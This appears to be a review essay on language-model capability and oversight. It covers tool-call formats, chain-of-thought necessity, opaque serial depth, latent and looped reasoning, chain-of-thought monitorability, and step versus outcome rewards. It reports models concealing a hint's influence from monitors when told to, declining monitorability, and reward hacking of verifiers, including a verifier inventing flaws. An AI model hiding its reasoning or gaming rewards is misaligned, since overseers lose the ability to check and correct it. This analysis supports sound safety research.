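The gain from Python rose by 37.5 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6-Sol. About a quarter of that rise, 9.7 points, came from a lower JSON score. GPT-5.6-Sol's score with Python was only 0.9 points higher than GPT-4o's with JSON, well within the margin of error. A user who always picked the better format would have seen almost no improvement on this test between the two models.

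Line-break errors explain the rest of the rise. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini often wrote a backslash and an "n", the code for a line break, where the script needed an actual new line. Python rejected these scripts, and the researchers counted the answers as wrong. The models may have chosen the right tools and inputs in many of these cases, so software that corrected the line breaks before running the script could probably have recovered some of the lost points.

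Without those three models, average accuracy was 82.3% with Python and 78.0% with JSON. This difference is a fairer estimate of how much Python helps a model that can write a valid script. Across all 14 models, accuracy averaged 77.0% with Python and 78.6% with JSON.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the benefit of Python depends on a model's generation. The models' release dates only partly support this. GPT-5.4-mini failed on line breaks, although it came out seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which did not. The benefit did not rise steadily across the Anthropic models either. Sonnet 5, the newest of the three Sonnets, gained less than Sonnet 4.6.

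Results on longer tasks are also less consistent than the error-compounding argument implies. In a separate test of 52 questions that each required 2 to 20 sequential calls, Python raised Sonnet 5's accuracy from 80.8% to 96.2%. It lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's from 96.2% to 90.4%, a difference of three questions. Altogether, six models did better with Python, seven did worse and one did equally well.

However, this test did not really measure how well models use tool results, because the tools were stand-ins that returned their inputs. For example, to find the perimeter of a square whose side equals a circle's circumference, the model had to calculate the circumference in its own script before passing it to the next tool. With real tools, the output of one call may be impossible to predict.

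Python had a clearer advantage when a task needed many independent calls. With JSON, Sonnet 5 made every call when a task needed 70, but always left some out when it needed 100. With Python, it made all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol also made all 100 with JSON, so the limit is not inherent in the format.

A program can use fewer tokens because each extra call adds less text. Going from 30 calls to 48 added 1,538 tokens with JSON (about 85 per call) but only 155 with Python (about 9 per call). Below roughly 26 calls, Python used more tokens in total because its instructions were longer. This is a practical version of Lin and Xu's argument about token budgets, with the benefit appearing only on large enough tasks.

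People can read both JSON and Python, so a developer who switches from JSON to Python still has a readable interface. The switch may even make some things easier to check, because a script shows a whole sequence of calls in one place. But a monitor can step in between JSON calls made one after another, while a script may run to the end before anyone sees a result. Patel and colleagues did not test either possibility.

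### A test that would separate the effects

A better experiment would run each model with no tools, with code execution only, with web search only, and with both. The difference between the first two results would be that model's gain from code. Comparing the fourth result with the others would show whether the gains from code and search add up or whether both tools solve the same problems.

The comparison should use several sizes of one open-weight model family, and researchers could repeat it on a few leading commercial models. Each condition would need the same amount of inference compute, which a model without tools could use for longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

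The test would also need problems of several lengths, because better models can solve short problems without the interpreter while still needing it for longer ones. If the gain from code disappears even on the longest problems that matter in practice, the sceptics are right. Researchers could make the result more precise by estimating the compute-equivalent gain at each length.

The test would also need far more problems than ArXivMath has. For the difference between 91.3% and 93.9% to be three times its standard error, researchers would need about 1,900 independent problems in each condition. Using the same problems in every condition would reduce that number somewhat.

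Part of this would take little extra work now, because Anthropic already runs Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools at several levels of reasoning effort and records the cost of each. Another set of runs, with code execution but no web access, would show how much of Fable 5.1's 4.1 points comes from the interpreter.

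## Do the strongest models still need to write out their reasoning?

An interpreter takes over steps that a model might get wrong. With a chain of thought, the model still does the steps itself, but it writes down the results so that later forward passes can use them. Without writing out their reasoning, the strongest models can now solve many problems that earlier models could not, but they still seem to need to write it out for long chains of dependent steps.

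At first, larger models gained more from writing out their reasoning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) popularised the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They found that it helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and often did worse than when they answered directly. Writing out a solution helps only if a model gets most of the steps right, and in 2022 only the largest models did.

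This history counts against the idea that readable steps always help small models most. But an even larger model might do the same steps internally, making the text redundant. How much a model can do without writing out its steps depends on how many operations its architecture allows in sequence and how well training has taught it to use them.

### Counting operations between two tokens

Korbak and colleagues' argument that reasoning on hard problems must pass through the text depends on opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do between two readable points. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define it precisely in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network into elementary operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one number. Operations that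 don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so the depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. They count operations rather than layers because some kinds of layer do more than others and people disagree about what counts as a layer.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. A hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. The count goes as follows:

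1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron does one multiplication and one replacement, which makes 2.
2. In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies its four inputs at the same time (1), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2), and does the replacement (1), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies its four inputs (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

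Adding *n* numbers in pairs takes about log₂ *n* rounds, so making a network wider increases its depth much less than adding layers does. Widening each hidden layer to eight neurons would increase the example's weights from 24 to 80, but its depth only from 9 to 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would add just 16 weights and increase the depth to 13.

For a Transformer, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the bound

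O(L(log T + log D))

where L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens in the text so far, and D is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the network. The O means that the depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. Every layer combines numbers within a vector, which takes about log D rounds. Attention also adds up contributions from as many as T tokens, which takes about log T rounds. The L layers run one after another, so their depths add up. The count starts again at each new token, because people can read the token.

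Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length. The bound is 4,490 operations for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. A 27-fold increase in parameters raises the bound by a factor of only 2.6. At that rate, doubling the bound would take about 11 times as many parameters. Text length has almost no effect, and doubling it adds only 20 operations to the largest model's bound. Mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than ordinary models.

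These are upper bounds because a shorter sequence of operations might produce the same output, and finding the shortest one is generally intractable. The definition also limits the total number of operations, because otherwise a giant table with an answer for every possible input would make any computation look shallow.

The depth bound of 11,662 is a limit on the model's capacity, not a count of the reasoning steps it takes. One useful step, such as recalling a fact, may take many operations, and the bound doesn't show how much of the capacity a model has learned to use.

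### Designs that avoid the written token

Other architectures can have far greater depth. A recurrent network passes a hidden vector from each token to the next, so an unreadable computation can run through the whole text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for such a network is O((L + T) log D), which grows linearly with the number of tokens, T, instead of logarithmically.

For a network with 100 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, reading a text of 131,072 tokens, the Transformer expression gives 100 × (17 + 12) = 2,900, ignoring constant factors. The recurrent one gives (100 + 131,072) × 12, or about 1.6 million. Doubling the length of the text would add only 100 to the Transformer's figure but would double the recurrent network's.

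Recurrent depth is a more modest change. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) defines a model's effective depth as its number of layers multiplied by its number of loops. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B, for instance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so its effective depth is 192 layers. The extra loops need more computation but no more parameters. Because the model still writes a token after the last loop, four loops increase its opaque depth about fourfold, however long the text is.

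Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the model's final internal vector back in as its next input, in place of a token, during part of the reasoning. The model can therefore do many passes without writing a word. This is latent reasoning in a fuller sense than looping, because the chain of unreadable passes can become as long as a chain of thought. If a model like the largest Gemma 3 fed back 100 vectors before writing anything, it would complete 101 passes, and its bound would rise from 11,662 to about 1.2 million.

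That calculation assumes people cannot read the vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume this too, but they consider the question open because researchers might find a way to translate the vectors into words. They also consider models with a permanent memory that only the model can read. Such a memory could store the results of any amount of earlier computation, so the model's opaque depth would have no limit.

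### A measure for use before training

Someone has to decide which points in a network count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge this but leave the choice to the user. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a more specific rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They call their measure NLS depth.

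Under this rule, a point counts as readable if the model learned in pretraining to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or images. Developers must not have added new kinds of output that people can't understand, or altered the model to treat its output as a different kind of data. They also must not train the model by passing error signals from later computation back through the token, since this could turn the token into a code that people can't read. Coconut's vectors fail the test, and so does a blend of several tokens fed back as one input.

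Developers can work out NLS depth from a planned architecture and training recipe before starting a training run. Sheffield and colleagues found that in open-weight models, NLS depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They expect slow growth to continue if developers keep scaling ordinary transformers. A "full-bandwidth" transformer could raise NLS depth enormously because it carries internal vectors from token to token alongside the text.

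The measure is convenient because it ignores most of what happens after pretraining. If reinforcement learning made a chain of thought illegible, the measure would still count its tokens as readable. It can also miss abilities that a model picks up from another model's output. Sheffield and colleagues worry that a deeper model could pass on skills that a low-depth model could not have learned alone. They recommend that developers publish NLS depth alongside direct tests of monitorability and of what models can do without written reasoning.

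### Four letters in four boxes

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tests this directly on a task in which every correct intermediate step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through 2 to 24 swaps. In one condition, it writes the contents of all four boxes after each swap, and in another, it may write only the final answer.

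To test whether the model uses what it has written, Xin replaced one step with a wrong but possible arrangement and let the model continue. Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C, D, and the first step swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 3. The correct result is C, B, A, D, but the altered text gives D, B, A, C. The next step swaps the contents of boxes 2 and 4. A model that relies on the text ends with D, C, A, B, while one that has kept track of the contents internally ends with the correct arrangement, C, D, A, B.

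These results are for the Qwen3 models that were trained further after pretraining. Guessing would be right 4.2% of the time, because four letters can be arranged in 24 ways.

| Parameters (billions) | Correct with steps, 24 swaps | Correct without steps, 2 swaps | Correct without steps, 4 or more swaps | Followed the altered step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 17.8% |
| 1.7 | 44.7% | 23.3% | 5.0% | 85.4% |
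| 4 | 85.0% | 46.3% | 4.8% | 91.3% |
| 8 | 69.3% | 44.7% | 5.1% | 94.1% |
| 14 | 99.7% | 58.3% | 3.9% | 99.6% |

The versions with only pretraining showed the same trend, following the altered step 16% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97% at 14 billion. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models did too, though the Llama models needed more parameters to reach the same rate. Eight of the 25 models Xin tested were versions of OLMo 2 from different points in training, and none could do the task well enough to be informative.

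On the longest problems, writing out steps didn't help the smallest Qwen3 model but raised the largest one's score from chance to almost 100%. The gain from written steps therefore grew with scale, as Wei and colleagues had also found, but it began at a few billion parameters rather than 100 billion. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, whether written reasoning helps a model evidently depends on its training as well as its number of parameters.

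Xin interprets the last column as evidence that larger models rely more on their written steps. Part of the rise must instead come from larger models being better at carrying out swaps, because a model that cannot do so will fail to follow an altered step even if it reads the step. Xin tried to correct for this by counting only problems on which the model got every step before the change right. The smallest model's rate then rose from 17.8% to 43.5%, and larger models still had higher rates. However, the correction does not account for mistakes that a weak model can make after the change.

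No model returned to the correct arrangement in more than 6% of runs, which is a better reason to think that models of every size depended on the text. When small models did not follow the altered step, they usually gave a different wrong answer, so they were not tracking the letters internally.

But a follow rate near 100% isn't necessarily good. The altered step contradicts the step before it, so a model that checked its work could detect and correct the error, which would lower its follow rate even though it was reading the text more carefully. Xin turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, and leaving it on might have led to more checking.

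### Larger models that depend less on their text

Xin's result seems to contradict an influential earlier one. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them, then recorded how often the final answer changed. On many tasks, larger models' answers depended less on this written reasoning.

Some of that difference may come from the measure. Xin reports that Bentham and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with three model families and found that small models often favour a particular answer option. A model that nearly always picks option A will give the same answer whatever happens to its written reasoning, so it appears to ignore that reasoning. After they corrected for this, dependence on the written reasoning closely followed accuracy, as it did in Xin's experiment.

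The choice of tasks matters more for the question of scale. Lanham and colleagues used ordinary benchmark questions, many of which a large model can answer without writing out its reasoning. Changing the written reasoning for a café sum makes no difference if the model already has the answer. Xin chose a task that no model in the study could do internally for more than a couple of swaps.

Even in Xin's task, the easiest problems show the trend that Lanham and colleagues reported. With two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest, so the steps became less necessary. With four or more swaps, accuracy without them stayed at chance. Sinha and colleagues' results on running totals show that similar limits can persist in much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3.

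Xin also discusses an experiment in which inserting errors into mathematical reasoning reduced larger models' accuracy much less than smaller models'. This is compatible with both results, since a strong model may recover either because it never needed the step or because it read the step and detected the error.

### Hard mathematics without working

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with reasoning turned off, Astra can do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks require an immediate number, because a model that cannot use its chain of thought may otherwise write out its working in the final answer or in the text of a tool call. OpenAI has no current plans to offer this setting to users, so it is mainly a test of what the model can do internally.

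For the same document, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the difficulty of the competition mathematics problems that models can solve half the time without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that the higher figure may be too high, because some of the problems could have been in Astra's training data.

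AISI published further results in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the accompanying report by Taylor and colleagues. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Astra's limit in the new results is problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the earlier models. The two estimates differ, but both put Astra's limit at roughly seven to nine times that of the best earlier model.

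A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may involve only a short chain of steps, because the student may spend most of the time looking for an idea, while the model may recognise the type of problem at once and need only a short calculation. A Transformer can also try several approaches in parallel within one pass, whereas a student mostly has to try them in turn. But a person could follow four swaps in well under a minute, and the models in Xin's study could not do so internally. Running Xin's task on Astra without written steps would be inexpensive and would show how far its ability extends to work that has to be done in order.

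Astra still needs written reasoning for some mathematics. For one set of tests, OpenAI selected problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports no sign that Astra can conceal such reasoning inside unrelated text.

When reasoning is turned on, Astra also writes less than GPT-5.6 Sol. At a medium effort setting, its chains of thought are much shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. OpenAI thinks the model both needs to write out its reasoning less and tends to do so less. Shorter chains of thought make the model's behaviour harder to predict. In three of OpenAI's tests, the difference in monitorability between the two models mostly disappeared when comparing longer chains of thought of similar length. In two others, on destructive actions and patients' opinions, Astra remained harder to monitor even at those lengths.

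A model that tends to write brief reasoning might still do better with longer reasoning, so brevity alone would not mean that the performance gain has gone. Only a reduced need for written reasoning would mean that. To measure the need, a researcher would have to compare Astra's accuracy on the same problems with different amounts of written reasoning.

### Better pretraining or a different architecture

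In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that the ability to work without text improves as a base model's perplexity falls. A base model has gone through pretraining only, and its perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token. A perplexity of 8, for example, means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

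A plausible explanation is that human text often leaves out the intermediate steps. A textbook may give a problem and then its answer, and an accountant's report may give a total without showing the addition. To predict the number, a model has to calculate it within one forward pass. As it gets better at predicting such text, it can do more of these calculations.

If this is right, developers cannot easily avoid the trend. They scale up pretraining to lower perplexity, and models would become able to do without written reasoning as a side effect. For this reason, the OpenAI team expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought, though it describes its measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

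The team also found that some architectural changes help models reason without writing text. This finding attracted interest because of reports that Astra uses recurrent depth. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats those reports as rumour, and Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang call them speculation. The LessWrong commentary *astra is hard to monitor* treats them as fact, but criticises some readers for concluding too much from them.

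OpenAI's public statements are narrower:

- According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), the company denies that Astra's thinking happens in a hidden layer. It accepts that the model writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors, but says that it did not intend this.
- Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".
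- The system card attributes little or none of Astra's increased control over the content of its chain of thought to changes in architecture. This is a statement about control, and does not exclude an effect of architecture on what the model can do without a chain of thought.

None of these statements settles whether Astra repeats its layers. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a number chosen only for illustration, then a model that ran 50 layers four times and an ordinary model with 200 layers would both have an effective depth of 200, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping can save parameters without making a model deeper than existing ones. The need for written reasoning therefore depends less on whether layers repeat than on how many layers run between two tokens.

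If the chief scientist's figure covers everything that happens between two tokens, it rules out anything like a long chain of Coconut's vectors, but not some benefit from extra depth. Nobody knows how doubling a model's depth affects how hard a problem it can solve internally. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a more useful comparison than GPT-4.

### Extra loops in small models

Astra's design is secret, but Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang could vary the number of loops in two open models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B. They ran each with its usual four loops, then with six and eight. If looping replaces written reasoning, a model with more loops should be able to show less of its reasoning in text without losing accuracy.

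Their tests measured monitorability by adding a piece of information to a question and checking whether the reasoning acknowledged it. In five of the eight tasks, the information was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. Another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the guess. The researchers counted only questions on which the guess had made the model more likely to be right.

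When the models were told to conceal this influence, deeper looping made it harder to detect on three tasks. On the other five, monitorability changed little or followed no clear pattern. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same with more loops, and changes in accuracy did not predict changes in monitorability. Text length did not fully explain the decline in monitorability.

Accuracy stayed stable, so these results are hard to use as evidence about latent reasoning. If the extra loops had done useful reasoning, we might expect the models to have solved more problems, but on most tasks they did not. The models ran four loops by default, and a model designed and trained for eight might use the extra loops better. The study therefore shows the effect of adding loops to a finished model, which is not quite what a developer of a new looped model would do.

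Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size, number of layers or effective depth, and did not find the looped models less monitorable in general. This comparison is less controlled, because the models had different training data and methods, and it covers only small models. Still, it gives no reason to think looping alone could explain a change as large as Astra's, especially when better pretraining is known to have a similar effect.

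### Unused depth

A network can be deep enough for a task without having learned to use that depth, which makes these findings easier to reconcile. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has a bound of 8,754 operations. Without written steps, it solved only 5% of the problems with four or more swaps in Xin's task, about the same as guessing. Four swaps of four letters should not require thousands of operations in sequence, so the model probably had enough depth but had not learned to do the task in one pass.

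A model can therefore get much better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning before it reaches the limit that its architecture sets. That would explain how Astra could handle problems about eight times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, even if Astra is no more than twice as deep as GPT-4. It also makes the slow growth in Gemma's bounds less reassuring. The theory guarantees that some problems require written steps, but those problems may be far harder than the ones on which current models happen to need them.

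Whether the gain from written reasoning shrinks then depends on how fast models improve both with and without it. Suppose that a model with a time horizon of *h* minutes solves a problem of *t* minutes with probability *h* / (*h* + *t*), an invented rule that gives even odds when *t* equals *h*. Without written reasoning, the horizon rises from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes in the institute's first estimates. Suppose that with written reasoning it rises from 5 hours to 40.

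| Problem | Model | Success without written reasoning | Success with written reasoning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Earlier | 26.5% | 96.8% | 70.3 |
| 10 minutes | Later | 75.6% | 99.6% | 24.0 |
| 10 hours | Earlier | 0.6% | 33.3% | 32.7 |
| 10 hours | Later | 4.9% | 80.0% | 75.1 |

The gain from written reasoning falls by two-thirds on the short problem but more than doubles on the long one. In both cases, the horizon with written reasoning stays about 80 times as long as the horizon without it. A researcher who tested only the short problem would conclude that written reasoning was becoming obsolete.

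The figures of 5 and 40 hours are made up, and the result depends on them. If the horizon with written reasoning had stayed at 5 hours, the gain on the long problem would have fallen slightly, to 28.4 points. The institute's estimates cover only the work models do without text, so they show that the need for written reasoning has declined on problems of a given length, but not that it has declined on the hardest problems models can solve.

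The sceptics are therefore right that models can solve a growing number of short problems without writing out their reasoning, but current evidence suggests that long sequential problems still require it. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought is "progressively diminishing". Monitoring can become less reliable even as written reasoning adds more to performance, because a harmful decision within a ten-hour task may take only a few minutes' thought.

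If a large model's architecture passed on its internal vectors as well as its tokens, the model would no longer have to write out its reasoning on long problems either. The benefit of writing it out would then depend on whether words were still a useful way to store results, which can't be determined from any existing bound on depth.

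## Does checking each step still improve results?

Written steps can be useful even when a model doesn't need them as working memory, because a separate program, called a verifier, can check them. The verifier may be a neural network or an exact proof checker. It can reject a faulty step before the model builds on it, choose among several attempts, or supply the reward in training.

In 2023, checking each step clearly beat checking only the answer. DeepSeek then trained a strong reasoning model on final answers alone. For proofs, which have no final answer to compare, it went back to checking the reasoning. In mathematics, exact proof checkers now seem less necessary for finding proofs and more important for confirming that they are correct.

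### Rewarding steps or answers

Suppose a model works out the café's muffin sales as "3 × 14 = 44, and 44 + 14 = 56". The total is right because the two mistakes cancel. Outcome supervision, which checks only the final answer, would reward this solution. Process supervision scores each step, so it would mark the first step as wrong.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two at OpenAI by training reward models to score solutions. For process supervision, they did the following:

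1. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from a collection called MATH, with one step per line.
2. People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. They labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.
3. A reward model learned to predict these labels. Its score for a solution was the product of the probabilities it gave to each step being correct.
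4. For each of 500 test problems, the reward model picked one of many new solutions, and the researchers checked its final answer.

With this scoring rule, one doubtful step sharply lowers a solution's score. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of 90%, but if one of them drops to 40%, the score falls to 37%. The rule also favours short solutions, since forty steps at 99% each give only 67%.

The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the outcome-supervised one for 72.4%. Davidson and colleagues report this 5.8-point gain as a relative improvement of about 8%. The estimate that checking steps was worth roughly 8 times the training compute assumed a gain of 8 points. With 5.8 points, the same formula gives a little under 5 times.

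The gap widened as the reward models had more solutions to choose from. If a model solves a hard problem only 2% of the time, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of including a correct one. A majority vote will miss it if any wrong answer is more common, but a good verifier can still find it.

Lightman and colleagues also tested the reward models on recent American exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training. They used each reward model to choose from 100 solutions per problem.

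| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition mathematics) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

Process supervision did best on every exam, but its overall lead of 9.1 points over outcome supervision somewhat overstates its advantage, because the outcome-supervised model did worse than a simple majority vote on the three AP exams. Process supervision led the better of these two alternatives by 4 to 8 points on each exam.

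The two large reward models also had different training data. The outcome-supervised model learned from about ten times as many solutions, while the process-supervised model learned mostly from wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using base models with about 200 times less pretraining compute. The large process-supervised model provided the labels instead of humans. Process supervision gave better results than outcome supervision with every amount of data tested.

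Part of process supervision's advantage came from cases like the muffin sum. Outcome supervision improved noticeably when the large model graded whole solutions as correct or incorrect, replacing a program that checked only the final answer. Process supervision still did better, probably because it shows where a solution went wrong. On hard problems, most attempts contain a mistake, so marking a whole attempt as wrong gives the reward model little information.

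The lead therefore appeared at two scales, but the data also differed, so the results can't show whether it grew or shrank. A 2022 experiment by Uesato and colleagues had found similar accuracy with both methods on school problems. Lightman and colleagues think that experiment used too little process supervision to show the advantage.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) concludes that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better, but says that this may not hold outside mathematics. It also says that the method trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. In these experiments, however, only the reward models learned from the step labels, and the model that wrote the solutions was not trained on the reward models' scores.

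### Why DeepSeek set step rewards aside

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek did train the model that writes the solutions. It used simple rules to reward an experimental version, R1-Zero, for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but it didn't score the reasoning itself. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

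DeepSeek had also tried step-level reward models, and gives three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people cannot label enough steps.
- Models learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to fix this costs compute and complicates the process.

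DeepSeek still found that reward models that check each step were good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs. They sampled at most 1,860 solutions per problem, and picking the best of 1,860 can make any type of solution at most 1,860 times as common. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If a flaw in the reward model made some empty but plausible kind of step 2.5% more common relative to the rest in each round, the total increase would exceed 1,860 times after about 305 rounds. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds. A reward model can therefore be accurate enough to choose among attempts but still be a poor target for training.

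Outcome rewards can also fail on smaller models. DeepSeek first tried them on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and AIME scores barely improved. The rewards worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. A likely reason is that DeepSeek's method compares 16 answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing if all 16 are wrong. The chance of that is 85% for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, but only 0.3% for one it solves 30% of the time.

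By this argument, step rewards help most when problems are hard for the model, whatever its size. A larger model benefits less from them on the same problems but may benefit again on harder ones. Parameter count is not decisive, since DeepSeek later used outcome rewards to bring a 7-billion-parameter model with specialised mathematical training to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version.

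DeepSeek's R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

### Checking whole proofs

Ten months later, DeepSeek returned to checking reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that outcome rewards were enough for models to reach near-perfect scores in competitions with numerical answers. But models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and approved proofs with obvious flaws.

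Their verifier reads a whole proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The researchers trained it to match mathematicians' scores. At first it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it listed, so they trained a second model to check whether those flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

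The model that writes the proofs also assesses them. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment, which depends on whether the assessment is accurate and well argued. If a proof scores 0, the model can still receive 0.24 for rating it correctly, but it receives nothing for rating it perfect. For a proof that scores 0.5, an accurate assessment brings the total reward to 0.62, compared with at most 0.50 if the model rates the proof perfect.

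This design addresses many of DeepSeek's earlier concerns. Nobody has to divide a proof into steps, and the second model makes the verifier harder to fool. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the models also replaced human labels entirely.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. Human experts graded the proofs. These results took a lot of inference compute, because the system started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

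Shao and colleagues found that the model's proofs improved substantially when it could revise them up to seven times using its own assessments. This result is more useful than their main comparison, which is with other companies' systems and does not isolate the gain from checking. Some of the improvement may come from the extra compute, but the model was also good at picking out its best proofs, which extra attempts alone would not explain.

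### Step rewards in 2026

Small models still seem to benefit from rewards for each step, called process rewards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), training raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from 33.1% to 53.8% with outcome rewards and to 63.7% with process rewards. However, a mixture that gave process rewards 10% of the weight reached only 49.3%, less than outcome rewards alone. Either a small amount of process reward does harm or results vary by several points between training runs.

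*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) also found an advantage for process rewards in training agents to analyse data. With outcome rewards alone, the agent's outputs became less varied and its reward stopped rising after 200 training steps, but neither happened with process rewards.

*OASES* (2026) compares two model sizes on questions that require several searches. The best weight for the process reward was 0.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one, although any positive weight gave better results than none at both sizes. This fits the idea that larger models need less guidance, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A reward with a small weight can also make a large difference, so the lower best weight doesn't show that the larger model gained less.

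The size of the verifier may matter less. *DRT* (2026) trained models to reason about images and text, and found that verifiers with 14 billion parameters or more gave results within one point of a verifier with 235 billion. The largest verifier led to the shortest reasoning, which takes less compute but isn't necessarily easier to follow, since Roytburg and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped small models more.

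Developers can also combine step-level and outcome supervision. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trained step-level reward models on both step and outcome labels, and these models did better than models trained on step labels alone at every size tested. None of these results shows whether step rewards would still beat outcome rewards at the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

*VeriGate* (2026) reports that reward hacking also remains a problem for learned verifiers. In mathematics, proofs can instead be written in a formal language and checked without relying on a judge's opinion. In Lean, the most prominent of these languages in recent AI work, a core program called the kernel checks every logical step.

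*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to train a verifier for ordinary written proofs. It translates each step into Lean and labels the step correct if Lean accepts the translation. Lean's check is exact, but it applies to the translation, not the original step. In one of the paper's examples, Lean rejected a mathematically sound step because the translation referred to a known theorem in the wrong form.

### Finding proofs without a formal language

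Lean can help a model find a proof, provide training or certify a finished result, and scale has affected these uses differently.

By 2025, models no longer needed formal language to find proofs at the level of Olympiad medalists, although it had looked like a clear advantage a year earlier. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof, which works in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, the first time AI had reached silver-medal level. In 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2 and a version of Google DeepMind's Deep Think reached gold level in ordinary language. The problems and the amounts of compute differed, so these results don't measure how much Lean helped.

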